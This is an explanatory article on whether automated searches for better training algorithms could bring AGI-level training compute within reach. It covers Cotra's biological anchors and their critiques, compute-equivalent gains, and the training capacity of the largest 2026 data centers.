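# Reaching AGI-Level Training Compute Through Automated Algorithm Search: How Feasible Is It?

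## What is being asked, and the units used to answer it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that would match skilled humans across nearly all cognitive tasks. Training such a system may take more computation than any company or government can supply. Larger training runs could close the gap, and so could better training algorithms, which need less computation for the same result. Human researchers once did all the work of finding better algorithms, but computers can now do it too, by generating many candidates, testing each one and keeping the best. This search uses the same pool of chips as the final training run, so whether AGI is reachable this way depends partly on how much computation the search uses compared with how much it saves.

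### Training a neural network

Leading AI systems are neural networks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a neural network as layers of simple processing units, loosely inspired by neurons in the brain, with connections of varying strength between them. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight or parameter. Training, rather than a programmer, sets these numbers. It usually starts from random values and adjusts them over many steps so that the network makes fewer mistakes on example data.

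*microgpt*, by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, fits the whole procedure into 200 lines of code. The program generates plausible names. Its network has 4,192 parameters, according to The Daily Compress' *microgpt* (2026), a summary of Karpathy's guide. The network trains on 32,000 names, one per step. At each position in a name, it assigns a probability to each of 27 possible next symbols: the 26 letters and a marker for the boundary between names.

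The *loss* measures how bad these predictions are. For each prediction, it is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the symbol that came next. An untrained network spreads its guesses about evenly, so the right symbol gets a probability near 1 in 27 and the loss is about 3.3. After 1,000 steps the loss is about 2.37, equivalent to giving the right symbol a probability of about 1 in 11.

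The same step repeats between those two figures. The program calculates how a slight increase in each parameter would change the loss. The *optimizer*, here a common one called Adam, then moves every parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss. The *architecture* is the arrangement of units and connections; microgpt has a single layer of the transformer, the design most leading models use. *Hyperparameters* are settings the designer fixes before training, such as the number of layers or the size of the optimizer's steps. A search for better training algorithms can change any of these three.

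### Training compute and search compute

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers with a fractional part. It is a unit of work, whereas FLOP per second (FLOP/s) is a unit of speed. The word "compute" can mean either, and the difference matters because some research needs few operations in total but many chips at once.

Chips are usually compared with Nvidia's H100, which has a peak speed of about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s in 8-bit arithmetic. Training runs achieve only part of that peak, often 30 to 40 percent, a share that engineers call utilization. At 35 percent utilization, one H100 performs about 6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per day.

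*Training compute* is the total number of operations used to train a model. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) calculates it for AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. AlexNet went through 1.2 million training images 90 times. Making a prediction for one image took 0.75 billion multiply-and-add pairs, each counted as two operations. Working out the corrections takes about twice as many operations as making the prediction, so the total triples. The product is about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, which the H100 above could do in twelve minutes. As a check, OpenAI calculated the total from the hardware. Two chips running for five and a half days at a third of their peak speed also come to about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Counted the same way, training microgpt takes only about 2 × 10⁸ FLOP, assuming seven symbols per name.

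*Search compute* is the total number of operations used to generate and test candidate algorithms before the final run. One example from OpenAI's list is Neural Architecture Search, a project in which a program proposed network designs and trained each one to see how well it did. Training one candidate took about 1.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, less than training AlexNet took. The program trained 12,800 candidates, so the search took 1.9 × 10²¹ FLOP.

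That project had two nested loops. The *inner loop* trains a single network by adjusting its parameters. The *outer loop* changes the training algorithm, runs the inner loop again and compares the results. OpenAI plotted the 1.9 × 10²¹ figure next to AlexNet on a chart of training runs, although the figure is the total compute for the outer loop and no single network in it was large.

Human researchers also run an outer loop. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) adds up the compute used in the experiments behind 36 innovations found in two leading open models. Training all the models for the paper that introduced the transformer took 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which one H100 can do in less than a day. These totals are lower bounds on the compute researchers used, since published papers leave out most failed attempts.

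### Comparing one algorithm with another

Researchers measure how much better a new algorithm is by converting the improvement into compute. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) calls the result the *compute-equivalent gain*. Suppose a model trained with 10²¹ FLOP scores 60 percent on a test, and an improved version trained with the same compute scores 70 percent. If the old method would need 5 × 10²¹ FLOP to score 70 percent, the gain is 5.

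*Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that better algorithms had, over seven years, cut the compute needed to match AlexNet's accuracy by a factor of 44, which would put the requirement at about 10¹⁶ FLOP.

Improvements can yield a smaller gain together than the product of their separate gains. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) combined a set of improvements to language models and measured a 7.9-fold gain, while multiplying the separate gains had predicted 21.7-fold. They also found that some gains grow with the size of the training run, so they define the gain as a function of compute rather than a fixed number.

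*Effective compute* is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms relative to a fixed reference year. Barnett assumes that the compute needed for a given level of language-model capability falls by a factor of about 3 each year. With 2024 as the reference year, the algorithms of 2026 would be nine times as efficient, and a 10²⁶ FLOP training run using them would count as 9 × 10²⁶ effective FLOP. Such rates are uncertain. For image recognition, *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) estimates that better algorithms doubled effective compute every nine months, with a 95 percent interval from under four months to more than two years. According to *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), the effective compute behind language models had grown about 22-billion-fold since 2014, or a little over ten orders of magnitude (factors of ten), and slightly under two-thirds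 of those orders of magnitude came from physical compute.

*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, relies on this measure but lists several weaknesses. One that bears directly on AGI is that algorithmic progress may reduce the compute needed for existing capabilities faster than it makes new ones possible. A ninefold reduction in the compute needed to match a 2024 model is therefore good evidence about models of that standard, but weaker evidence about a system nobody has trained.

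### The 2018 debate over the largest experiments

OpenAI's analysis found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, which started an argument about how far this growth could go. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go-playing program, had used about 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet. OpenAI thought the trend could continue for several more years and urged preparation for systems far beyond existing ones.

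Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, a guest post for the research project AI Impacts, asked who would pay. The largest experiments were growing tenfold in slightly under a year, while the price of computation fell tenfold only every 4 to 12 years. Carey concluded that the cost of the largest experiment was rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. (The footnoted sum mistakes 0.97 years per tenfold increase for 0.97 tenfold increases per year. The corrected range is 1.05 to 1.3 years, which hardly affects the argument.)

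Carey started from a cost of about $10 million for AlphaGo Zero. At that pace, an experiment would cost $20 billion after 3.5 to 4.5 years, roughly what Amazon or Google spent on research and development in a year when Carey wrote. After five or six years it would cost $200 billion, or 1 percent of US GDP. Allowing for much cheaper specialized chips, Carey estimated that the trend could last ten years at most.

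The trend broke sooner. A 2021 forum note, *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening*, found that the compute used in the largest training runs doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021, when the trend implied about ten doublings. Spending has since climbed to the scale Carey had in mind. According to Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026, though that covers everything the company runs, not one experiment.

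Carey also compared what such sums could buy with three milestones: simulating a human brain through an 18-year childhood, simulating one for the roughly 300 years a person would need to play as many games as AlphaGo Zero did, and simulating the whole evolution of nervous systems. The evolution figure is at least fourteen orders of magnitude above the median figure for a childhood, and far beyond any plausible budget. Carey thought AGI would need less compute than simulating evolution, because that simulation would have to include the search for a learning algorithm, whereas human designers would more likely provide one "at no computational cost", or at very little.

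Garfinkel, in *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”*, another guest post for AI Impacts, drew a more pessimistic conclusion from the same data. If compute had grown faster than people realized, each unit had produced less progress than they thought, and the growth was less sustainable. Garfinkel allowed that an argument from a compute threshold could still work. Anyone making it would have to estimate the threshold from independent evidence, show that the trend would reach it before the money ran out, and show that having that much compute would be nearly enough. Garfinkel doubted that anyone could make all three steps convincing. The third step depends on the learning algorithm.

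In the forum discussion of *On AI and Compute*, a 2019 post that broadly accepted the two lower milestones, a reader objected to Carey's assumption that finding the algorithm takes no compute. The reader argued that a human lifetime corresponds to one training run, such as the few days in which AlphaZero, AlphaGo Zero's successor, went from knowing nothing to superhuman play. Evolution corresponds to the work before that run, such as changing the architecture and tuning hyperparameters. If that work normally takes more compute than the run itself, the childhood milestone leaves out most of the compute required. Evolution then serves as an upper limit, and the question is how much of the search human foresight can skip.

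Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate from company accounts that the final runs of released models took 9.6 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute spending in 2024. The shares for the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai were 22.6 and 12.3 percent. The remainder is not all search, because it also includes making synthetic data and training unreleased models. These are also shares of spending rather than operations, and experiments tend to get fewer operations per dollar than final runs do. Still, the reader was probably right that the work before the final run is the larger expense. But the ratio at OpenAI is about nine to one, far below fourteen orders of magnitude. Human judgment and decades of earlier research, which does not have to be repeated, seem to remove nearly all of the search that evolution had to perform.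 Whether that would hold for an algorithm that leads to AGI is unknown, since these companies were mostly improving methods that already worked.

### The feasibility condition

The disagreement comes down to the size of one term in a short inequality. A project can succeed only if

(number of candidates × cost of testing each) + cost of the final run ≤ available compute

with every cost in FLOP. Carey took the part in brackets to be close to zero. The forum objection makes it the largest item.

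The search must fit within the available compute and find an algorithm efficient enough for the final training run to fit as well. If training AGI with existing algorithms would take R operations, and the best candidate has a compute-equivalent gain of G, the final run takes R/G operations. Suppose, for illustration, that R is 10²⁸ FLOP and the available compute is 10²⁷ FLOP. If the search finds a gain of 20, the final run takes 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which leaves 5 × 10²⁶ for the search. That is enough for 50,000 tests at 10²² FLOP each, or 50 tests at 10²⁵. If the best gain is 8, the final run alone needs 1.25 × 10²⁷ FLOP, so the project fails however little compute the tests use.

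The terms depend on one another. Using less compute per test allows more candidates, but each test then has to use a small training problem, called a *proxy task*, and an algorithm that does best there may lose its advantage in a run a million times larger. Researchers call the survival of that advantage *scale transfer*. The inequality also leaves out time. A thousand independent candidates can train at once, but a search that builds each candidate on the results of the last has to train them one after another. Finally, R may not exist, because existing algorithms might not reach AGI with any amount of compute. In that case, the search would have to find a method that can do something existing algorithms can't, and reducing compute would not be enough.

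R also depends on what counts as AGI. Carey's childhood milestone is for a system that can solve about as wide a range of problems as an eighteen-year-old. A system that matches skilled adults in nearly every kind of mental work also has to know law, surgery and chip design, and probably needs more training. Some people would also require it to learn unfamiliar tasks quickly. A commenter on *On AI and Compute* rated blackbirds well above AlphaZero because they cope with the real world without millions of practice rounds. Under that definition, a larger run of an existing algorithm might never qualify, however well it scored on tests of knowledge.

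AGI requires less training compute under definitions that let a model use a web browser, or generate many answers and pick the best, because part of its ability then comes from additions made after the main training run. Davidson and colleagues found that, on the tests where they helped, most such additions improved performance more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. Adding them typically cost less than 1 percent as much as the original training. The gains were often confined to one kind of task, so they matter more if AGI is defined by a list of particular jobs than if it is defined by general ability.

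The definition also affects the resources the search needs, because the outer loop can select only for what its tests measure. One short training run is enough to check whether a candidate lowers the loss on a small network, but checking whether it produces a system that can do a skilled person's job for a month requires a far larger run, after which the system must complete a month's worth of that work.

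## How much training compute general capability might need

In the feasibility condition, R is the number of operations needed to train AGI with existing algorithms. No one has trained AGI, so estimates of R must rely on indirect evidence. The best-known attempt, Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), derives six amounts of computation from biology, such as the amount a human brain performs while growing up, and treats each as a possible training requirement.

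Cotra estimated the training compute needed for transformative AI (TAI), meaning software that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She pictured a model that could raise economic growth about tenfold, either by doing a wide range of jobs or by speeding up research. TAI is close to AGI but not identical, since a system could transform the economy without matching people at everything. All six estimates assume 2020 algorithms.

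### The six anchors

Three of the anchors, which Cotra calls the neural network hypotheses, share one formula:

training FLOP = F × H × D

F is the number of operations the model performs per *subjective second*, the amount of experience a person would have in one second. Cotra puts the human brain at about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and sets F higher, at 10¹⁶, because a model designed by people will probably be less efficient than an evolved brain. D is the number of training data points, which depends on the number of parameters, P. Assuming roughly the same ratio of parameters to operations as in existing networks, Cotra sets P at 3 × 10¹⁴. Scaling trends then suggest that D is 1,700 × P^0.8, or about 6.5 × 10¹⁴.

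H is the *horizon length*, which is how much subjective time has to pass during training before it is clear whether a change to the model was an improvement. This takes about a second for a program that predicts the next word, but it might take years for one that learns to run a company. Cotra called H the biggest source of uncertainty and split it into three ranges, with medians of 32 seconds, 9 hours and 1 year.

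With a one-year horizon, the formula gives 10¹⁶ × 3.2 × 10⁷ × 6.5 × 10¹⁴, or 2 × 10³⁸ FLOP, while Cotra's median is 10³⁸. Cotra's medians come from combining probability distributions rather than multiplying central values, and for the shorter horizons they are 7 to 20 times lower than the formula's results.

| Anchor | What Cotra multiplies | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Brain's FLOP/s × 32 years × 1,000 | 10²⁸ | 5% |
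| Neural network, short horizon | F × about 32 seconds × D | 10³¹ | 20% |
| Genome | F × about 5 years × D, with P set by the genome | 3 × 10³³ | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | F × about 9 hours × D | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | F × about 1 year × D | 10³⁸ | 15% |
| Evolution | Animals alive × FLOP/s each × time | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| More than any anchor | (none) | (none) | 10% |

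The case for long horizons rests on how slowly neural networks learn. OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3 was trained on about 3,000 years' worth of text and was still less useful than a person at almost every job. Cotra thought a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as people do. Natural selection probably produced that ability by acting on differences between animals over whole generations, so training might need data points of similar length. Shorter data points may be enough, because human reviewers can reward a good first step without waiting for the outcome, and a long decision can often be built from short pieces of reasoning.

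Real training would mix short and long tasks, and small changes in the mixture greatly affect the compute required. In one of Cotra's toy models, a fixed share of the data goes to one-second tasks, the same share of the remainder goes to tasks ten times as long, and so on up to about 32 years. Lowering that share from 80 to 20 percent raises the average horizon from 15 minutes to 4.4 years, so training needs about 150,000 times as much compute.

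The lifetime anchor is based on the computation a human brain performs over 32 years, rather than on the formula. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s for 10⁹ seconds, that comes to 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra multiplied this by 1,000, partly because models need much more experience than people do, and reached 10²⁷. Cotra then cut off the low end of the distribution, reasoning that if 10²³ or 10²⁴ FLOP were enough, some company would already have trained a transformative model. This raised the median to 10²⁸.

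For the genome anchor, Cotra kept the long horizons but replaced P with the 7.5 × 10⁸ bytes of information in the human genome. Evolution searched over compact genomes that build large brains, not over the brains themselves, and researchers might be able to do the same. This anchor is the closest of the six to automated algorithm search, since a genome is partly a recipe for a learning system. Cotra doubted that anyone could quickly design such a network, because each parameter would have to control millions of operations instead of the usual 1 to 100.

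By 2022, Cotra's median had moved from about 2050 to 2040, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), a retrospective by the blogger Scott Alexander. It moved mainly because Cotra had come to think that automating AI research alone would be enough to transform the world, and that models trained with short horizons might manage that. In January 2026, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra gave a 10 percent chance that AI would almost fully automate AI research by the end of the year, and a 5 percent chance that it would outdo the best human expert in every field. Soon afterwards, in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), Cotra called the accompanying forecasts for software engineering much too conservative.

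### Counting what evolution computed

The evolution anchor is an estimate of all the computation in animal brains since neurons first appeared, some 600 million years or roughly 10¹⁶ seconds ago. Cotra took the typical animal over that time to be something like a nematode, a tiny worm, with about 10²¹ alive at once. One well-studied species has some 7,500 synapses, the connections between neurons, so Cotra allowed each worm 10⁴ FLOP/s:

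10²¹ animals × 10⁴ FLOP/s × 10¹⁶ seconds = 10⁴¹ FLOP

Leaving out larger animals matters less than it might seem. Seven billion people at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each total 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP/s, slightly less than the worms' 10²⁵, and there were no people for most of that time.

At this rate, evolution performed 10²⁷ FLOP every 100 seconds. According to *Evolutionary argument for human-level AI*, a reference page on the Alignment Forum, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom estimated in 2012 that matching evolution's total would take more than a century of Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip. A literal rerun is therefore infeasible. That total can still serve as an upper bound, but only if it includes everything a rerun would need.

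### Corrections to the evolution anchor

Ahuja and Schmidt's *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (2023) collects the main criticisms of the 10⁴¹ FLOP estimate and records how far each would move it. Several concern the environment, since a rerun of evolution would have to simulate the world in which brains evolved and the bodies that sense it and move through it. Jennifer Lin raised this point without putting a number on it. Nuño Sempere suggested comparing the compute needed to that of a computer that can run Minecraft, at 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s, or a supercomputer that simulates Earth's atmosphere, at 4 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. Over 10¹⁶ seconds, these would add 5 × 10²⁷ and 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP, both negligible next to 10⁴¹.

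But this assumes that all the animals can share one such simulation. The Minecraft computer serves a single player and performs 50 million times as many FLOP per second as Cotra allots to a worm. If every worm needed surroundings that detailed, the total would be 5 × 10⁴⁸ FLOP. Simulating the environment could take almost no compute or far more than simulating the brains, depending on how detailed the environment must be for natural selection to work. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 15 hours on that question and made little progress.

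At the other extreme, a blogger called Meanderingmoose based an estimate on the number of atoms to be simulated. It assumes one FLOP per atom per second for ten billion people, then multiplies by a million to cover other life and the environment, giving a total of 10⁶⁰ FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt reply that the factor of a million seems arbitrary and that arguably not every atom in every person mattered to the development of intelligence, although one FLOP per atom per second is very probably too low.

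Ege Erdil started from energy instead. Landauer's principle sets a minimum amount of energy for erasing one bit of information. Dividing Earth's yearly energy budget of 4 × 10²⁴ joules by that minimum gives about 10⁴⁷ erasures a year. Erdil then lowered this by eleven orders of magnitude, because one FLOP requires hundreds of erasures, living things use far more energy than the minimum, most of the energy has nothing to do with evolution, and Earth is much warmer than the first calculation assumed. A billion years at the remaining 10³⁶ FLOP a year comes to 10⁴⁵ FLOP. (Astral Codex Ten mistakenly attributes this figure to Cotra, whose own was 10⁴¹.) Ahuja and Schmidt replaced the theoretical minimum with the measured efficiency of human bodies and brains, and got 2 × 10⁴⁰ and 6 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP. These are reassuringly close to Cotra's total, but the compute needed to simulate the environment remains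 uncertain, since simulating a process can take more energy than the process itself.

Shulman and Bostrom pointed out that anyone who asks how intelligence evolved must live on a planet where it did, however unlikely that was. Because of this observer selection effect, Earth's success is weak evidence of how often evolution produces intelligence, and a rerun of evolution might have to last much longer or be repeated many times. Erdil estimated that the effect could raise the compute requirement by up to a factor of a million, to 10⁴⁷ FLOP, using a model by the economist Robin Hanson in which only one planet in 10²⁰ produces a civilization that spreads through space.

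The penalty is much smaller than 10²⁰ because lengthening one run raises the chance of success more than adding separate runs. Suppose evolution must complete several very improbable steps in order. With six steps, the chance of finishing grows roughly as the sixth power of the time available, so if the original odds were 1 in 10²⁰, a run about 2,000 times as long would be likely to succeed. With three steps, the run would have to be about 5 million times as long.

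Erdil also gave a reason to make no correction. If hard steps were evenly spaced, the latest would have happened about 300 million years ago. The abilities that set humans apart appeared within the last 10 million years, so perhaps they required no further improbable step. However, Cotra's count starts with the first neurons, 600 million years ago, so a rerun of evolution from that point would still have to pass the step at 300 million years ago.

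On the other hand, natural selection is inefficient, which suggests the anchor may be too high. Ecology determines the size of animal populations regardless of how much computation they use, and luck often decides which animals survive. Engineers could simulate fewer animals and select among them with more reliable tests. They have already produced some skills with far less computation than evolution used. AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft, took about 10²³ FLOP to train, roughly what evolution used in a hundredth of a second. Cotra still left the anchor at 10⁴¹, as a rough allowance for things the count omits, such as the precursors of neurons. Marius Hobbhahn, of the safety organization Apollo Research, would cut the anchor's weight from 10 percent to 3.

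It is unclear how much the compute could be reduced. Compute is proportional to population, so a rerun with 10¹² animals instead of 10²¹ would take 10³² FLOP. Some participants in forum debates object that evolution drew on design information built up in genomes and ecosystems and varied many features of animals at once, rather than searching by simple brute force. Reducing the rerun's compute might remove the variations that led to intelligence. Lin's criticism supports this concern, since evolution explored kinds of brain wiring that researchers don't yet know how to specify.

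The usual answer is that language models already do many things that once seemed to need evolution, so some of the obstacles must have easier solutions. Skeptics reply that people could have said the same when early computers began to prove theorems, yet AGI did not follow for at least fifty years. The successes show that parts of the search can be skipped, but they don't show that the rest of it can be.

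### Can biology set the requirement at all?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist known for warning about AI, rejects the method altogether. In Ahuja and Schmidt's summary, he argues that progress comes from new kinds of algorithm, and that the computation used by a brain or evolution doesn't constrain a design nobody has thought of yet. No amount of compute would have turned ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, into GPT-3. He expected a new approach to arrive well before companies could afford Cotra's larger anchors.

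Shulman and others reply that new algorithms mostly follow growth in compute, because researchers soon find the best methods for the hardware they have. On that view, breakthroughs are part of the trend. Astral Codex Ten finds that no shift of the kind Yudkowsky described had occurred by February 2026, though Yudkowsky was right to expect AGI sooner than Cotra did. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that the methodological objection still stands and that Cotra got the hard part, estimating the compute for AGI, badly wrong.

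The objection is strongest against using the anchors as lower limits. A human childhood shows that some learning system, given what evolution built into the brain, can reach general intelligence with about 10²⁴ FLOP. It doesn't show that a better system would need that much compute, or that engineers can find a system as good as the human one.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, thinks the requirement is far lower than the anchors suggest. *Foom & Doom 1* argues that intelligence has a fairly simple core that language models lack. As evidence, Byrnes cites the human cortex, describing it as a more or less uniform learning algorithm repeated about 100 million times. The instructions for building it fit in a small genome, and the same brain that evolved on the savannah later invented computers. Byrnes expects that once researchers understand the algorithm, a single gaming graphics card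 could train a human-level system from scratch, with a thousand times less compute than language models used in 2022. At 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, a plausible speed for such a card, a year of training would take about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP.

Byrnes argued in an earlier post, *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”*, that if the brain's learning algorithm is very different from a neural network's, Cotra's factor of 1,000 has no basis, because a copy of that algorithm should need about as much experience as a person. The right factor might even be well below 1, because the figure of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is for imitating neurons, and one line of code that calculates a sine can replace 30 neurons that produce a regular wave. Byrnes thought there was a more than 25 percent chance that training would cost less than $10 million. But that estimate depends on assumptions that Byrnes stated without defending or fully believing,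 including that the algorithm is simple enough for people to understand.

Cotra's market argument, that companies would already have trained such a cheap system, doesn't apply to an algorithm nobody knows. As an example of a simple answer that stayed hidden, Byrnes pointed to causal inference, the study of how to tell causes from correlations, which confused researchers for decades until Judea Pearl and others found a simple framework. Byrnes expected language models to help with research but doubted that they would discover the missing algorithm themselves. If Byrnes is right, a search project's final training run would need very little compute, and nearly all the difficulty would be in finding the algorithm.

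Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, are much more pessimistic. They estimate that the brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP/s, at least 100,000 times Cotra's figure. At that rate, a 32-year lifetime would take 10²⁹ to 10³⁰ FLOP, before any allowance for inefficient algorithms.

They multiply ten probabilities, each conditional on the earlier steps, to estimate a 0.4 percent chance of transformative AGI by 2043. They give 60 percent to inventing the algorithms, 40 percent to finding a way for AGI to learn faster than people, and 16 percent to running it for less than $25 an hour. Together these come to 3.8 percent. The other seven probabilities, which cover cheap robots, chip and power production, regulation, war, pandemics and similar obstacles, account for the rest of the reduction. They define AGI as a system that can do nearly all valuable work at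 human cost or less, and require it to be deployed at scale. A machine that matched skilled people at every kind of mental work but cost $1,000 an hour would not qualify. Their estimate is therefore weak evidence about R, but it shows how much harder AGI is to reach when the definition includes robots and running costs.

### What the models of 2026 show

The largest training runs of 2026 used roughly 10²⁷ FLOP, estimated from the number of chips, their speed and the length of training. One brain would perform that much computation in a thousand lifetimes by Cotra's estimate, but in only 12 to 116 days by Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's.

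Cotra's anchors are for 2020 algorithms, so a 10²⁷ FLOP run has to be converted to 2020 terms before it can be compared with them. If algorithmic efficiency has tripled every year since then, as Barnett assumes, a 10²⁷ FLOP run in 2026 is equivalent to about 7 × 10²⁹ FLOP in 2020. With the 30 percent yearly improvement that Astral Codex Ten attributes to Cotra's model, it is equivalent to only about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

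METR, which tests AI systems, measures progress by how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. In early 2026 it estimated this time at about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on software tasks, with a 95 percent interval from 5 to 66 hours. The model solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. Cotra guessed that the true figure would pass 100 hours by the end of the year. By late 2026 leading models often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

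METR's time horizon measures the length of tasks a finished model can do, while Cotra's horizon length, H, is the amount of experience needed for each data point in training. Astral Codex Ten uses METR's results to rule out the shortest H, on the grounds that models already handle tasks of a few seconds and are not AGI. But models that learned mostly by predicting the next word, with an H of about a second, can now do a day's work. This suggests that training on short pieces carries over to much longer tasks, which makes the short-horizon anchor more plausible. That anchor's median of 10³¹ FLOP is about 14 times the larger of the two adjusted figures.

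For the same reason, the long-horizon anchor looks less plausible, at least for software, and so does the genome anchor, which also relies on training episodes that last for years. Cotra adds that long projects may not need long horizons, because people usually divide a year's work into tasks of a few weeks. Models have also far exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP, the bottom of the lifetime anchor's range, without matching skilled people at nearly all mental work. This shows that 10²⁴ FLOP is too little only for the algorithms tried so far, so it doesn't weaken Byrnes's argument.

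The medium-horizon anchor is harder to judge. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026 AI systems will succeed half the time at some software tasks that would take a person years or even decades, where the tasks need few new ideas and are easy to check. For 90 percent reliability, the expected length falls to hours or days. In early 2026, Cotra still rated AI below human researchers in research judgment and creativity. We would expect this pattern if horizon length still matters, since models do best where feedback is quick. Skills whose value shows only after weeks might still need far more compute than software engineering did.

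Some forecasters now base the requirement on measurements of AI systems instead of guesses from biology. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), from the team behind the AI Futures Model, describes a model that uses METR's time horizons to estimate the effective compute needed to automate coding. These measurements cover software, so extending them to general capability requires another assumption.

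The evolution anchor still works as an upper bound, because 10²⁷ FLOP is fourteen orders of magnitude below it. Cotra's original reason for high estimates was that efficient learning might take a lot of compute to train, and progress on software hasn't settled that question. In 2020 Cotra calculated that about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP should be enough to train a model specifically to master unfamiliar video games as quickly as people do. The largest runs now use 50 times that much, though on other kinds of training. Yet in January 2026 Cotra still expected that AI probably wouldn't be able to match a top player at a complex game released after its training by the end of the year, even with time to practice.

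## The largest training run possible in a few months

The compute available for a single training run is the product of four numbers:

training FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilization × seconds

Llama 3.1 405B, a language model that Meta released in 2024, is a good test of the formula. According to Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks the compute used in AI, Meta trained it on 16,000 H100s for 72 days, or 6.2 million seconds. Meta used 16-bit arithmetic, in which an H100 peaks at about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. At 40 percent utilization, the formula gives 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which matches Epoch's figure.

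Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic doubles the peak speed, but rounding errors are larger, so training needs more care. In 2024, Epoch expected developers to switch by 2030.

### The largest sites in late 2026

In August 2026 the largest AI data center was Colossus 2 in Memphis, which belongs to Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) estimates its capacity at the time as 1.1 million H100-equivalents. By late November it had grown to 1.475 million, according to Epoch AI's *Data centers*. The table applies the formula to both figures, assuming 40 percent utilization.

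| Length of run | 1.1 million, 8-bit | 1.1 million, 16-bit | 1.475 million, 8-bit | 1.475 million, 16-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 5 × 10²⁶ | 3 × 10²⁶ | 7 × 10²⁶ | 4 × 10²⁶ |
| 30 days | 2 × 10²⁷ | 1 × 10²⁷ | 3 × 10²⁷ | 1.5 × 10²⁷ |
| 90 days | 7 × 10²⁷ | 3 × 10²⁷ | 9 × 10²⁷ | 4.5 × 10²⁷ |

For comparison, Lee (2025) found in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that the largest site in December 2025 could do 23 GPT-4-sized training runs a month in 16-bit arithmetic. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. The formula gives about 70 such runs a month for Colossus 2 a year later.

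In 8-bit arithmetic, the site now performs almost exactly 10²⁶ FLOP a day. Training at Cotra's short-horizon anchor of 10³¹ FLOP would take the site 270 years with 2020 algorithms. With Barnett's threefold yearly improvement in algorithms, the same training would now take about 136 days, while with a 30 percent yearly improvement it would take 56 years. Uncertainty about algorithms therefore affects the training time far more than uncertainty about the size of the site.

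The data center with the most power doesn't always have the most computing capacity, because some chips perform more operations per watt than others. On November 6, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranked Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, first with 1,037 megawatts (MW), ahead of Colossus 2 with 946 MW, but Colossus 2 had more computing capacity. New Carlisle uses Amazon's Trainium2 chips and has 818,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* (2026), or about 790 per megawatt. OpenAI's site at Abilene, Texas, uses newer Nvidia chips and has 1.02 million H100-equivalents on 824 MW, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* (2026), or about 1,240 per megawatt. Later in November, Epoch raised its estimate for Colossus 2 to 1,246 MW, which put the site first on both measures.

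These are estimates from satellite images, permits and company filings. Epoch AI expects its capacity figures for record-holding sites to be within a factor of 1.3 of the truth about 80 percent of the time. The figure for Colossus 2 is firmer than most because SpaceX disclosed chip counts to investors. However, a single training run can't necessarily use all the chips on a site. SpaceXAI shares Colossus 2 with Anthropic and the coding company Cursor, and AI data centers typically draw an average of only 60 to 80 percent of their power capacity because of idle time and maintenance.

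### How large actual runs have been

The largest training run in Epoch AI's records is that of Grok 4, SpaceXAI's 2025 model, which Epoch estimates took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Colossus 2 could now do that much computation in five days.

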